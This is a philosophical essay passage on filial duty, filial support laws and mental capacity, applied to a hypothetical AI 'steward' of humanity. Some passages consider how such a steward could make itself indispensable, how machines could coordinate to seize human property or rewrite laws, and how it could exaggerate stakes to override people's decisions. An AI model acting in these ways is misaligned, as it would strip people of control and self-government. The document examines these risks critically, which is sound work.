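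Mills locates the special good of the parent-child relationship in the fact that nobody chose it, which is also what makes filial duty puzzling. (Parents do normally choose to have a child, but not which child they get.) On this view, because friends can leave each other, it is a great good to belong to some relationships that are unchosen and unconditional. Children owe their parents what comes from taking part in such a relationship, and usually not money. But a great good does not always create a duty to provide it. For example, a happy marriage is a great good, but nobody has a duty to accept a proposal.

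Keller places filial duties within a "reciprocal relationship", but Welch argues that Keller cannot define this term without running into problems. If it means only that both sides have benefited at some time, a father who disowned his son over a B in mathematics keeps his full claim, because he once provided special goods. If it means that both sides must benefit now, a mother with dementia loses her claim once she has nothing left to give. Keller says that duties weaken when parents are to blame for the relationship's breakdown. This gives the right answer in both cases, but Welch calls it ad hoc, because a theory about goods does not explain why blame should matter.

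### Adding gratitude to special goods

Welch's own theory supplies the explanation by making special goods the way in which children express gratitude. A grown child must provide a special good when four conditions hold:

1. The parent needs it.
2. The child can put herself in a position to provide it.
3. The parent has provided special goods to her, or does so now.
4. Providing it out of gratitude would not undermine the respect between them.

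A mother might look after her children well and then walk out when they are teenagers, knowing how badly this will hurt them and not caring. She satisfies the third condition, but gratitude to someone who treated them with such disregard might show that the children lack self-respect, so the fourth condition fails. The mother with dementia has shown no disregard for anyone, so she keeps her claim. This improves on Keller, who could reach the same verdicts but not explain them.

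The second condition is more troublesome. Keller asks whether a daughter can pay for her father's care, while Welch also asks whether she could arrange her life so that she can. If a better-paid career is open to her, she may have to take it. Yet she chooses a career at twenty-two, without knowing whether her father will need ten years of nursing or none. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Welch also asks whether she would have to go without children to save money for him. Welch answers that nobody has to give up a serious interest. But if seeing the world is a serious interest, a daughter can avoid her duties by taking a long trip, almost as easily as she could by letting a friendship lapse.

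### More than one source

Each of these accounts handles some cases well and others badly, so filial duty may have several sources. Anders Schinkel takes this pluralist view. Past sacrifices, present needs and the relationship itself can all support general obligations, such as being grateful to one's parents or giving their needs special consideration. Social conventions strengthen or weaken these obligations. A child's specific duties therefore depend partly on the care her society provides.

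Conventions differ even within one country. De Valk and Schans (2008) asked people aged 50 to 80 in the Netherlands whether children should care for sick parents. 57 per cent of Turkish immigrants and 51 per cent of Moroccan immigrants agreed, compared with 11 per cent of Dutch respondents. Schinkel concludes that people in different settings have different obligations as well as different opinions, partly because a mother who has long relied on an expectation is hurt if her daughter suddenly ignores it.

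He thinks a convention binds only if it meets important needs without producing significant harm or injustice. A Moroccan woman who grew up in Europe can come to reject a convention, but she has to be consistent and give up the parts that benefit her as well as those that burden her.

Pluralism fits more cases than its rivals but gives less guidance on each. If a father sacrificed a great deal and later became a stranger, Schinkel can list the reasons on both sides but has no rule for weighing them. He doubts that outsiders could weigh them precisely, since they do not know the family well enough.

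### When a nurse could do it equally well

Suppose a nurse could wash Daniel, feed him and manage his pills as well as Ruth can. On English's view, Ruth could hand these tasks over but would be expected to keep visiting for as long as she and Daniel are friends. On Dixon's view, she would still have some duty even if the friendship had ended. Jeske would probably say the nurse can take over the washing but not Ruth's part in an intimate relationship. For Keller, the washing has become a generic good that Ruth no longer owes, although she still owes her father her company. Schinkel likewise thinks good public care greatly reduces what children must do but leaves them some visits and small practical tasks.

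But a generic task that others could do "equally well" sometimes provides a special good because of who does it. Daniel may not mind who buys his soup but care very much who helps him in the bath.

Welch's answer depends on who takes over. If professionals can readily provide nursing, it is not a special good, and her theory does not require Ruth to provide it. But she also argues that a son who leaves all the care to his sister or his wife has failed in his duty, even if his parents have everything they need, because he owes the gratitude himself and his wife does not owe it at all. It is hard to see why hiring a nurse should be acceptable if relying on a willing sister is not. Part of the reason is probably that the sister, unlike the nurse, gives up her time without pay, so fairness between siblings matters as well as gratitude to parents.

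### A steward is a poor fit for either role

These accounts also have to be stretched to cover an AI steward. Friends choose each other, and parents usually choose to have a child. A company would choose to build the steward, but neither the system nor most of the people in its care would have a say. The steward could still have duties, just as someone who happens to be the only adult near a drowning toddler must pull the child out. But that duty is owed to anyone in danger, so it would not put the steward in the position of a child caring for a parent.

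Friendship would be a dangerous basis for AI stewardship even if an AI could feel it. On English's account, the duties of friendship end when the affection does. That is reasonable between two adults who can both leave, but a steward in charge of hospitals and power stations could leave when the people depending on it could not. Kupfer also noticed that the dominant partner in an unequal friendship receives less advice and criticism than she would from an equal. A steward would need people to point out its mistakes, and people who had grown used to deferring to it might stop trying.

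It is also unclear what good only an AI could give humanity. If it alone could cure a disease, it would have a strong reason to do so, but so would a stranger who had the cure. Most of what people might want from an AI, such as medicine or transport, would be special only while nobody else could supply it. A steward could even make itself the only supplier. Suppose medical schools close because its diagnoses are better, and a generation later no human doctors are left. A theory based on unique ability alone would imply that the steward now owed people more care, but would not explain what had gone wrong. Likewise, a son who becomes his mother's only company by discouraging her friends from visiting deserves no credit for being irreplaceable.

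Goods that are special by nature seem even harder to find between an AI and humanity. A mother values a call from the child she raised. An engineer who spent years working with a system might similarly value hearing from it, but most people had no part in developing it.

### Do the rules for human roles transfer?

An AI might still follow the norms of a human role without being a friend or a child. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility for chatbots in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. They start by observing that the right behaviour depends on the relationship, because relationships differ in how much they involve care, hierarchy, transaction or mating. In one of their examples, a lonely and depressed user asks a chatbot for help, and it declines to discuss personal matters. This response would be a serious failure in a mental health screener but sensible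 in a mathematics tutor.

Earp and colleagues do not assume that human norms apply unchanged to AI systems, which probably lack conscious experience and do not tire. They also call relationships with these systems "layered" because the company that provides the system shapes how it and the user interact.

Both differences matter for filial norms. Limits on what a daughter must do exist largely for her own sake, since she has a job, a marriage and a need for sleep. Those limits wouldn't apply to a system with no life of its own to protect, so it could keep an old man company at three in the morning every night. Any limits on the system would have to be for his sake. Earp and colleagues warn of unhealthy dependence, and of unrealistic expectations that carry over into relationships between people. For example, a father used to a companion that never tires may come to think less of his daughter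 for needing rest.

The company that provides an AI companion has no real counterpart in most families. Nobody can rewrite Ruth's character overnight or start charging Daniel for her visits, but a company could do both with an AI companion. Norms for the companion's conduct would not protect Daniel unless they also bound the company.

The framework also has difficulty with a steward of humanity, because it deals with pairs such as teacher and student or carer and patient, while the steward would hold many roles at once. It might nurse one man, employ his daughter and decide his neighbour's claim for benefits. If the man told it in confidence that the neighbour had lied on the claim, the steward might have good reason to keep quiet as his nurse, but could not honestly do so as the officer deciding the claim.

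## Legal protection for the old: enforced support and property rights

Filial responsibility laws require people to support relatives who cannot support themselves, and they mostly apply to grown children whose parents are poor. If her father's nursing home goes unpaid, a judge may have to decide whether Ruth owes the money, even though philosophers disagree about why she owes him anything.

English common law did not require children to support their parents. The Elizabethan poor law of 1601 created that duty, and the American colonies copied it, according to Erickson (2023) in *Filial Responsibility Laws*. The law was meant to make families use up their own resources before the public paid anything. England repealed the duty in 1948, according to Public Health Post's *Shifting the Costs of Nursing Home Care*, but many American states kept it. Bulcroft et al. (1989), in *Filial Responsibility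 Laws*, found 30 states with such laws in 1988. SmartAsset's *An Overview of Filial Responsibility Laws* reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 27 by July 2025. Idaho, Iowa, Montana and Utah had recently dropped theirs. Erickson counted only 25 states and Puerto Rico in 2023. The totals probably differ because some of the laws are so narrow. Arkansas makes children pay only for state mental health services, and Nevada holds a child liable only under a written agreement.

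### Who pays, for what, and who can sue

A few states extend the duty beyond children, and in Alaska it can apply to grandchildren and siblings. When a parent has several children, North Carolina requires them to share the cost fairly. A Virginia court once ordered a man to pay his brother $8,000 towards past care, because the brother had been making monthly payments to their mother.

Most of the laws cover necessities. South Dakota lists food, clothing, shelter and medical attendance, while Tennessee limits the duty to medical costs. Indiana and West Virginia include funerals.

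In thirteen states a public authority can bring the claim, as expected of a poor law. Only a few states let parents sue. Some also let creditors sue, and these suits now account for most enforcement. Pennsylvania, for example, lets anyone with an "interest" in a poor person's care file a petition, and its courts have held that a nursing home has such an interest. Ten states also make failure to support a parent a crime, punishable in Vermont by up to two years in prison.

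A child who cannot afford to pay generally has a defence. A California court held that a child may meet his own needs first, and an Indiana court overturned a man's conviction because having a job did not prove he could afford to support his mother. A South Dakota court was stricter with a son who had a wife and children to support, reasoning that he could pay his father's hospital bill in instalments.

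In Connecticut the duty ends when the parent turns 65. The legislature added this limit in 1967, two years after Congress created Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. At the time, the state was spending heavily on enforcement and collecting very little. Erickson wants every state to adopt the same limit. Since most people in nursing homes are over 65, that would come close to repealing the duty.

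### The case of John Pittas

In September 2007 a woman who had finished rehabilitation after a car accident moved into a nursing home in Pennsylvania. She left for Greece in March 2008 with a large part of her bill unpaid, and in May the company that ran the home sued her son, John Pittas. Olson (2012) recounts the case in *Health Care & Retirement Corporation of America v. John Pittas*, an opinion for the Superior Court, one of the state's appeal courts.

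Three arbitrators found for Pittas. The company then went to a trial court, which heard the case over three days and ordered him to pay $92,943.41.

Pittas argued on appeal that the trial court had wrongly made him prove that he could not afford to pay. Olson agreed, as did the company, that the company had to prove he could. But the company had produced bank statements and four years of tax returns, and Pittas had testified that his net income was over $85,000 and that he had recently finished paying off a tax debt at $1,100 a month. He said he had other bills but did not document them, and the trial judge did not believe him.

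He also objected that the court had ignored others who might pay. His mother had a husband and two other grown children, and she was appealing for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with little money. Olson replied that the statute did not require the company to seek payment from them first. Pittas could have brought the relatives into the case himself, and if Medicaid paid, he would owe less.

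Finally, Pittas argued that no one had shown his mother to be "indigent". The statute does not define the word, so the court used its common-law meaning, which includes people who cannot pay for their own care, even if they are not destitute. Her income was about $1,000 a month, so she qualified. The court upheld the judgment in May 2012, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2013) declined to hear a further appeal.

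The reasoning does not depend on whether Pittas and his mother were close, what she had done for him as a child, or whether she wanted him to pay. She had already left the home, and the money went to the company. Nursing homes must still prove their case. In *Rest Haven York v. Deitz* (2014), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania ruled that an overdue bill was not enough to show that a parent was indigent.

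### How often nursing homes use these laws

In WHYY's *Nursing homes ask adult children to pay up for parents*, Penn State law professor Katherine Pearson said that nursing homes' claims against residents' adult children had surged in Pennsylvania since 2005. Hundreds ended in private settlements. Some homes wanted Medicaid applications as much as money, and used the threat of liability to make estranged children come back and apply on a parent's behalf.

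In most other states the laws are rarely used. When Congress made Medicaid harder to get in 2005, experts predicted a wave of lawsuits against children across the country, but according to ElderLawAnswers it never came.

Nursing homes have other ways to pursue families. Anderson and Carlson (2024), in *Nursing Home Debt Collection Practices Put Residents' Family and Friends at Risk*, surveyed advocates for consumers and older people in late 2023 and received 90 responses. Of those who answered, 56 per cent had seen nursing homes sue residents' children, but only 8 per cent had seen a filial support claim. The commonest claim was breach of contract, typically because a relative had signed the admission papers as the "responsible party". Since 1987 federal law has forbidden nursing homes to require a relative's guarantee of payment as a condition of admission, but the suits continue. (The survey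 cannot show how many families face them, since these advocates hear mainly from people in trouble.)

New York has no filial responsibility law, yet 24 nursing homes in one of its counties filed 238 debt suits between 2018 and 2021. Two-thirds of the suits mainly sought payment from relatives and friends. Repealing filial responsibility laws, as Anderson and Carlson recommend, would therefore stop only a small share of such suits. The National Consumer Law Center still proposes reforming "archaic laws", along with standard admission agreements, in *What States Can Do To Stop Nursing Home Debt Collection Against Families* (2026).

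In July 2025 Congress cut about $1 trillion from Medicaid over ten years, and Public Health Post argues that states and nursing homes may revive claims against adult children under these laws to make up the loss. The failed forecast of 2005 is a reason to doubt this, although these cuts are far larger.

### Singapore, India and Germany

Singapore designed its law for parents rather than creditors. It began as a bill that Walter Woon introduced in 1994 as a safety net for neglected parents, according to the National Library Board's *Maintenance of Parents Act*. Under the *Maintenance of Parents Act 1995*, on Singapore Statutes Online, a resident aged 60 or over who cannot afford basic needs may ask a tribunal to order an allowance from children aged 21 or over. The tribunal may make the order only if it finds it "just and equitable" and the child can afford the allowance after providing for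 their own household. An approved care home can also apply, but it must hold any unspent money in trust for the parent if the parent leaves.

Few parents seek an order. In *Speech by Mr Eric Chua, Senior Parliamentary Secretary*, Chua told Parliament in 2023 that just over 100 had done so the year before, and that most had settled at conciliation.

Parliament amended the Act that year, mainly because some claimants had mistreated their children. About a quarter of cases at conciliation and a third of those before the tribunal involved allegations of abuse, neglect or abandonment, according to REACH's *Public Consultation on the Amendments to the Maintenance of Parents Act*. One woman had left home at 17 to escape her mother's abuse. When her mother claimed maintenance, the woman wrote that the process had brought her close to a breakdown, then agreed in mediation to pay. Since July 2024,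 a parent with a record of abuse, neglect or abandonment has needed the tribunal's permission to claim, and the tribunal normally decides whether to grant it without contacting the child.

India's Maintenance and Welfare of Parents and Senior Citizens Act 2007 also works through tribunals, and it can require relatives who stand to inherit from a childless old person to support them. It protects property as well as income. If a mother gives her son her house on condition that he looks after her, and he fails to, a tribunal can cancel the gift.

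Germany keeps the duty in its civil code, but most families do not have to pay. Since January 2020, welfare offices have been able to recover the cost of a parent's care only from a child who earns more than €100,000 a year before tax.

### Why money is easier to compel than attention

Since July 2013, China's law on the rights of the elderly has required family members who live apart from an old person to visit or send greetings often. The law sets no number of visits, so judges have to choose one. That July, a court in Wuxi ordered a woman to see her 77-year-old mother at least once every two months.

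Orders to visit a parent are hard to enforce. If a son refuses to pay support, a court can take the money from his wages, but nobody else can make his visit for him. A court can also check a payment exactly, whereas a son can obey an order to visit by sitting in his mother's kitchen for an hour and looking at his phone. Money buys the same nursing whether or not he sends it willingly, but a visit, which Keller calls a special good, loses much of its value if his mother knows that a judge ordered it.

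A parent who goes to court for support can even lose the attention he wants from his children. REACH describes an old man in a Singapore welfare home whose son, a manager, refused to support him. The father would not claim because he feared losing this son and any chance of seeing his other children. The workgroup that proposed the 2023 amendments first intended to let an official claim on behalf of such parents without their consent. But a third of more than 1,000 people surveyed thought the parent's wishes should prevail, so the workgroup settled for a power to trace the children and call them to conciliation. *Older people and filial support laws* notes that older adults rarely try to compel support and that most family care is voluntary.

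In *State v. Flontek* (1998), which Erickson discusses, Ohio's supreme court held that "support" in the state's law meant only financial support, partly because a wider reading could lead to the prosecution of children whose elderly parents needed medical care but had refused it. A daughter who might go to prison if her father stayed untreated would have a strong reason to override his refusal.

theAsianparent reports that Seah Kian Peng, a member of Singapore's Parliament, said the country's Act does not seek to enforce filial piety. The tribunal can now make an allowance conditional on steps such as the parent attending counselling for gambling. It can also settle disputes over a child's access to a parent, which removes an obstacle to visiting without ordering anyone to visit.

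### What abandonment defences imply

At least eight American states excuse children from supporting parents who abandoned or failed to support them. Plutarch reports that Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, similarly released sons from supporting a father who had not taught them a trade.

Erickson concludes that the laws treat the duty as reciprocal, which fits the debt and gratitude accounts. These defences would make little sense if the duty came from the parent's need, since an old man who abandoned his family needs food as much as any other. Biology cannot explain them either, because he is still the father.

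Gratitude explains these defences better than debt does. California's defence applies only if the parent was able to provide support during the abandonment, so a father who spent his son's childhood in hospital keeps his claim. He may have provided nothing to repay, but he may still have wanted to help. English's friendship account fits the defences worst, since none of them excuses a son merely because he and a decent father drifted apart.

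But gratitude cannot explain all of these laws. Alaska can require a man to support a brother who never raised him. Pennsylvania's statute binds parents as well as children, and Tucker Arensberg's *Filial Support Is Alive and Well for Those Who Receive Care* reports that the state's supreme court has applied it to the New Jersey parents of a disabled adult son. These provisions are easier to understand as ways to save public money, and the abandonment defence as a limit on whom the state can fairly bill.

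Legislators also have to decide how much abandonment should cancel a parent's claim to support. In Pennsylvania it must last ten years, so a father who left for nine keeps his whole claim. Singapore's tribunal can reduce the allowance rather than cancel it, which seems fairer. People may also accept a duty that they would not want a court to impose on others. Chua cites a 2019 survey in which 96 per cent of Singaporeans aged 15 to 64 agreed that they should care for their parents "regardless of their qualities and faults", but Parliament still made it harder for abusive parents to claim.

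### Hanson's retirees

All of these laws depend on a court with power over the child. Pittas had to pay because Pennsylvania could have taken the money if he had refused. People might have no such power over an AI steward.

Robin Hanson suggests a form of safety that does not depend on filial duty. In *Retiring Humans*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he recounts comparing humanity's future among machines to retirement in a talk to about 70 retired people. His listeners appreciated the analogy, he writes, but many people still think that only empathy stops workers from killing retirees and taking their property, or Americans from doing the same to Mexicans. Hanson thinks there are also economic reasons.

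A thirty-year-old worker has a reason to respect an old woman's property even if he dislikes her, because he keeps his savings in the same banks and owns his flat under the same law. If he and his friends could seize her flat, lenders would fear more seizures, and his own flat would lose value. AI systems that traded with and lent to one another under the laws that protect people's land and shares would have a similar reason to leave people's property alone.

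Legal protection avoids the evolutionary objection to filial care because it does not require machines to love anyone. Property rights also leave people free to run their own lives, since owners do not need a carer's approval to spend their money.

However, property is only part of what keeps retirees safe. A single room in an American nursing home cost a median of $108,405 in 2021, and Anderson and Carlson report that Medicaid is the primary payer for 62 per cent of residents. These residents depend on taxes that workers agree to pay, partly because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Machines would not have that expectation, because they will never become elderly humans. Moravec's plan for humanity's retirement had to rely on taxing the robot companies and denying robots the vote.

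Machines might also coordinate more easily than workers do. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that robots could coordinate to kill their human masters, because the difference between robots and humans marks out a large group in a way that no difference in present societies does. Retirees are not set apart from workers in this way. History gives the objection some support. In 1942 the United States government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes on the West Coast, and many lost farms and businesses while property law continued to protect their neighbours. A defender of Hanson could reply that machines would also differ from one another, and that older models might resist a precedent for taking property from anyone obsolete. That reply is weaker if the machines are copies of a single system or can make binding promises to spare one another.

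Machines would not have to break the law if they could change it. They could tax land that people own and machines do not need, or set fees that only people would struggle to pay. Legislatures already change the rules that old people live under. *"Filial Support" Laws* recounts that in 2005 Pennsylvania moved its filial support statute into its family law code and packaged the change with tighter Medicaid rules. Older Pennsylvanians could at least vote against the legislators who did this. Humans would need to keep some comparable power over the rules, which property rights alone would not give them.

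Hanson's argument is weakest if machines stop needing the institutions they share with people. If machines could check one another's code and enforce their own agreements, they might leave human banks and courts behind, and cheating a human would then do little damage to trust among machines. People might keep full legal title to things that machines no longer wanted, much as an old shopkeeper still owns his shop after all the young people have left the village. Another reader of Hanson's blog doubted that humans would stop working so completely, because owners of machines would still pay for human waiters and tennis teachers. Such work would keep people trading with one another, but it would not give machines a reason to trade with people.

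Even secure property rights protect people less once someone else can act in their name. Among Anderson and Carlson's respondents, 38 per cent had seen nursing homes seek guardianship of a resident while collecting a debt. One described a home that refused to take back a legally blind woman after a hospital stay until she signed over access to her bank account. She signed while lying on a gurney, with no one to read her the papers, and the home then drained tens of thousands of dollars from the account.

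## Being surpassed and losing abilities: when may someone else decide?

Before a court puts someone else in charge of an old woman's money, a judge has to decide whether she can manage it herself. It doesn't matter that someone else would manage it better, since someone nearly always would. A good accountant could manage most people's savings better than they do, but nobody thinks this entitles him to take control of the money.

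An AI steward would resemble the accountant in almost every field, because it would be more capable than the people it serves. Its claim to decide for them would therefore depend on whether they had lost abilities or were only less capable than the AI.

### Two ways of falling behind

Relative diminishment means being surpassed by others while one's own abilities stay the same. Absolute diminishment means losing abilities. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov did not become a worse player, so his diminishment was purely relative. A retired club player who can no longer remember how the knight moves has declined absolutely, regardless of how well computers play.

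Being surpassed and losing abilities often happen together, as they have for Daniel, who has forgotten how to do things that his daughter now does well. But one can happen without the other. If a husband and wife of ninety grow forgetful at the same pace, both lose abilities but neither falls behind the other.

AI has already surpassed some doctors at diagnosing written cases, without the doctors losing any medical knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on such cases, those without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent.

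People who are surpassed without losing any ability can still lose a great deal, such as a job and the respect that came with it. But a courier who loses his work to a van can still run as fast as before, and he is just as competent to decide where to live.

### How English law tests capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, opens with principles that protect people from being hastily judged unable to decide. Others must assume that a person has capacity until it is shown that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide until they have taken "all practicable steps" to help her, or merely because she makes an unwise decision.

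The test has two parts. First, the person must be unable to make a particular decision at a particular time because she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. (The Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* discusses each of these abilities.) Second, this inability must result from an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, her mind or brain.

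An assessor could not rely on Daniel's dementia diagnosis alone to decide whether he could sell his house. She would have to try explaining the sale to him in a short summary, on a good morning, with the television off. He would need to remember the main facts only long enough to choose. If he could do this and then insisted on selling to his brother for half the market price, the bad bargain might justify a closer look at his reasoning, but it would not prove that he was unable to decide. If he could not do it, someone else would have to decide about the house.

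American doctors use a similar list of abilities, which Hawkins and Charland (2020) explain in *Decision-Making Capacity*. The list includes appreciation, which at a minimum means believing that the facts apply to oneself. Hawkins and Charland describe an old woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat what her surgeons had told her about amputation, but kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. She may well have lacked the capacity to refuse the operation, though a woman who believed her surgeons and preferred death to losing her feet could have had it.

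Hawkins and Charland add that any acceptable theory of capacity must imply that most ordinary adults have it most of the time. Fogal and Schwan cite a meta-analysis by Sessums and colleagues that found incapacity in 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults, 20 per cent of patients with mild cognitive impairment and 44 per cent of nursing home residents.

Neither test compares the person with anyone else. Under the English Act, people overtaken by AI would keep their capacity, because they could still understand and weigh what they could before, and being less clever than an AI is not an impairment of the brain.

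A single line between capable and incapable may still be too crude. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, imagine Medhi, a man with moderate dementia and leukaemia. He wants to join a risky early trial of a drug because he is convinced, despite repeated explanations, that it will cure him. He also wants to keep giving blood, as he has for years, but he can't remember the difference between giving blood and giving plasma long enough to compare them. A strict test would stop him from doing either, but it seems wrong to stop him from giving blood.

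Bromwich and Millum therefore separate the power to consent from the right not to be overruled for one's own good. The power to consent requires only the capacity to value things, which Medhi still has, since he takes pride in helping others. The right not to be overruled requires more, namely the capacity to be responsible for his decisions. So his consent to giving blood can count, while his carers may check that it won't harm him. Being surpassed by a machine would not remove either capacity.

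### Wikler's problem

In 1979 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles the majority to restrict the freedom of people with mild intellectual disabilities, for example by stopping them from signing contracts. The usual answer is that they would otherwise make bad decisions and suffer for them. But if the majority's greater intelligence is what justifies the restrictions, the argument does not stop where the majority would like:

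1. People of average intelligence may overrule people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good, because they are more intelligent and would decide better.
2. Gifted people are more intelligent than average people and would decide better than they do.
3. So gifted people may overrule average people for their own good.

Wikler responds by treating competence as a threshold. Many tasks require a certain amount of intelligence, and having more makes little difference. Someone who can understand a tenancy agreement is competent to sign it, and a law professor who understands hers more deeply has no greater right to sign it. He returned to the contrast between two conceptions of competence in *Cognitive Disability, Paternalism, and the Global Burden of Disease* (2010).

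In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) states a similar condition more fully. Overruling someone to get a better decision can be justified when that person is below some threshold of competence and the interference would do enough to prevent serious mistakes. It is not justified merely because the person interfering would decide even better than someone who is already "quite competent".

Wikler saw a weakness in the threshold. It depends on how hard the tasks are, which society decides. Banks write mortgage agreements that people of average ability can more or less follow. Simpler agreements would make more people competent to take out a mortgage, and harder ones would make some people incompetent to do so even though their minds had not changed.

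Wikler has also argued that a future majority with enhanced minds would be justified in restricting everyone else, just as the present majority restricts people it considers incompetent. A liberal can reply that everyone above a threshold of competence is entitled to freedom, and that no one falls below it just because others become more intelligent. This reply fails if the enhanced majority redesigns ordinary life to suit itself.

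### When no human can follow the decision

AI systems might do this redesigning without anyone intending it. If they came to run banking, electricity and drug approval in ways that no human could follow, the threshold for making those decisions would seem to rise beyond any human's abilities.

Whether someone else may decide depends largely on which decisions have become harder. Deciding whether to marry or move nearer one's grandchildren is no harder because a machine runs the power grid. Even technical decisions can often be made without expert knowledge. A woman consenting to a heart operation has to know its likely benefits and its risks, but not how to perform it. An airline passenger depends on the pilot's skill, but that doesn't make the pilot her guardian. Similarly, a parliament could rely on a machine to forecast the effects of each tax and still choose which outcome it wants.

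The duty to take all practicable steps also grows more demanding as the helper becomes more able. A system capable of running an economy should explain the options better than any civil servant, so the ability that seems to entitle it to rule also makes its rule less necessary. But people may be unable to tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had trained in AI literacy.

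A steward could also exploit the disputed rule that a riskier choice requires more ability. Under this rule, a patient might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it. Critics reply that ability does not vary with the stakes. In Hawkins and Charland's example, a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten gets no worse at it when her place at chef school depends on the next one. The rule is really a way of protecting people. An honest doctor might use it well, but a steward that described every disagreement as a possible catastrophe could require more ability than anyone has.

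Voting is harder to defend than private choice, because voters decide for one another as well as for themselves. A right to make my own mistakes doesn't obviously include a right to impose them on my neighbours. Estlund, himself a defender of democracy, argues that if a large enough gap in competence can justify overruling a person, defenders of democracy have to explain why it could not also justify "epistocracy", or rule by those who know better. He was writing about human experts, and the challenge is greater if the expert is a machine that knows far more than any of them.

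One possible answer relies on symmetry. In a democracy, roughly speaking, nobody has a legal power over another person that the other does not also have over them, and a steward with sole control would end that. People could reasonably accept somewhat worse government to keep this symmetry, though probably not at any price. If human governments were heading for a famine that a steward could prevent, the case for letting it control the food supply would be strong. It would be much weaker for giving it everything else. (English law is strict about votes. Nothing in the 2005 Act lets a surrogate vote for someone, however severe that person's dementia.)

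Estlund also rejects the idea that a whole people is a single agent with its own right to self-government. An assessor can find out what Daniel understands by talking to him, but she could not do this with humanity, which consists of billions of adults, most of whom would pass the test.

### How falling behind could become forgetting

People who are at first only surpassed by machines might soon lose abilities as well. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "enfeeblement" for the danger that people will gradually lose the knowledge they need to maintain their civilisation as machines take over the work. They would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026).

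Enfeeblement could leave humanity less capable in absolute terms without any individual losing an ability. If nobody trained as an electrical engineer after 2040, existing engineers might keep their skills until they died, but younger people would never learn them. Dementia is easier to notice than this kind of decline because a daughter can remember what her father used to know.

Rousse, who draws on Christian's essay, thinks that losing the capacity to care is a greater danger than losing knowledge. By caring, Rousse means finding that things matter and getting involved with them. Caring in this sense need not be admirable, since drug cartels care about their business. The capacity to care consists of skills that fade without practice. People have to be open to what they did not expect to want, which is harder with an app that offers a ready-made menu of partners. They have to put vague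 unease into words, as women did with the phrase "sexual harassment". They also have to commit themselves without knowing how things will turn out, make promises to one another, and repair the damage when a promise fails. An assistant that drafts the complaint, recommends the safest option and rearranges the appointment leaves its user with less practice in these skills.

If this is right, the loss would be deeper than the one Russell describes. Bromwich and Millum base even the power to consent on the capacity to value, so people who cared about nothing would have no wishes for a steward to respect. But Rousse's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of decline, and research on dementia gives some reason to doubt it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska has argued, with evidence from patients, that many people with dementia go on valuing things after they can no longer pursue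 them unaided. If the capacity to value can survive the middle stage of Alzheimer's disease, it may well also survive reliance on good scheduling software.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Researchers have measured loss of skill directly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre,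 while doctors were getting used to the software.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were specialists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

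The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, for example, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that other differences between the patients remained, and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

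A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

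| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. From the first phase to the last, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and may have got used to waiting for it to point things out. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when such software is on. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after that. Their trial could have missed a small effect, especially since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations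 in the last phase. But the confidence intervals for both groups exclude a lasting fall in the odds as large as the 31 per cent estimated in Poland, although the two studies counted different growths.

Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs confirming. The Norwegian trial is not among the nine studies it appraises. The Polish study covered only about six months and the Norwegian trial less than four years, and all the doctors in them had already learned to do colonoscopies. The results therefore reveal little about enfeeblement in Russell's sense, which mainly concerns people who never learn the job.

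### Skill, power and capacity

A Polish specialist who misses more adenomas than he used to has lost some skill, and his patients have a reason to want him retrained. Nobody has a reason to become his guardian, because he can still decide whether to have a colonoscopy himself and whether to sell his house to the hospital.

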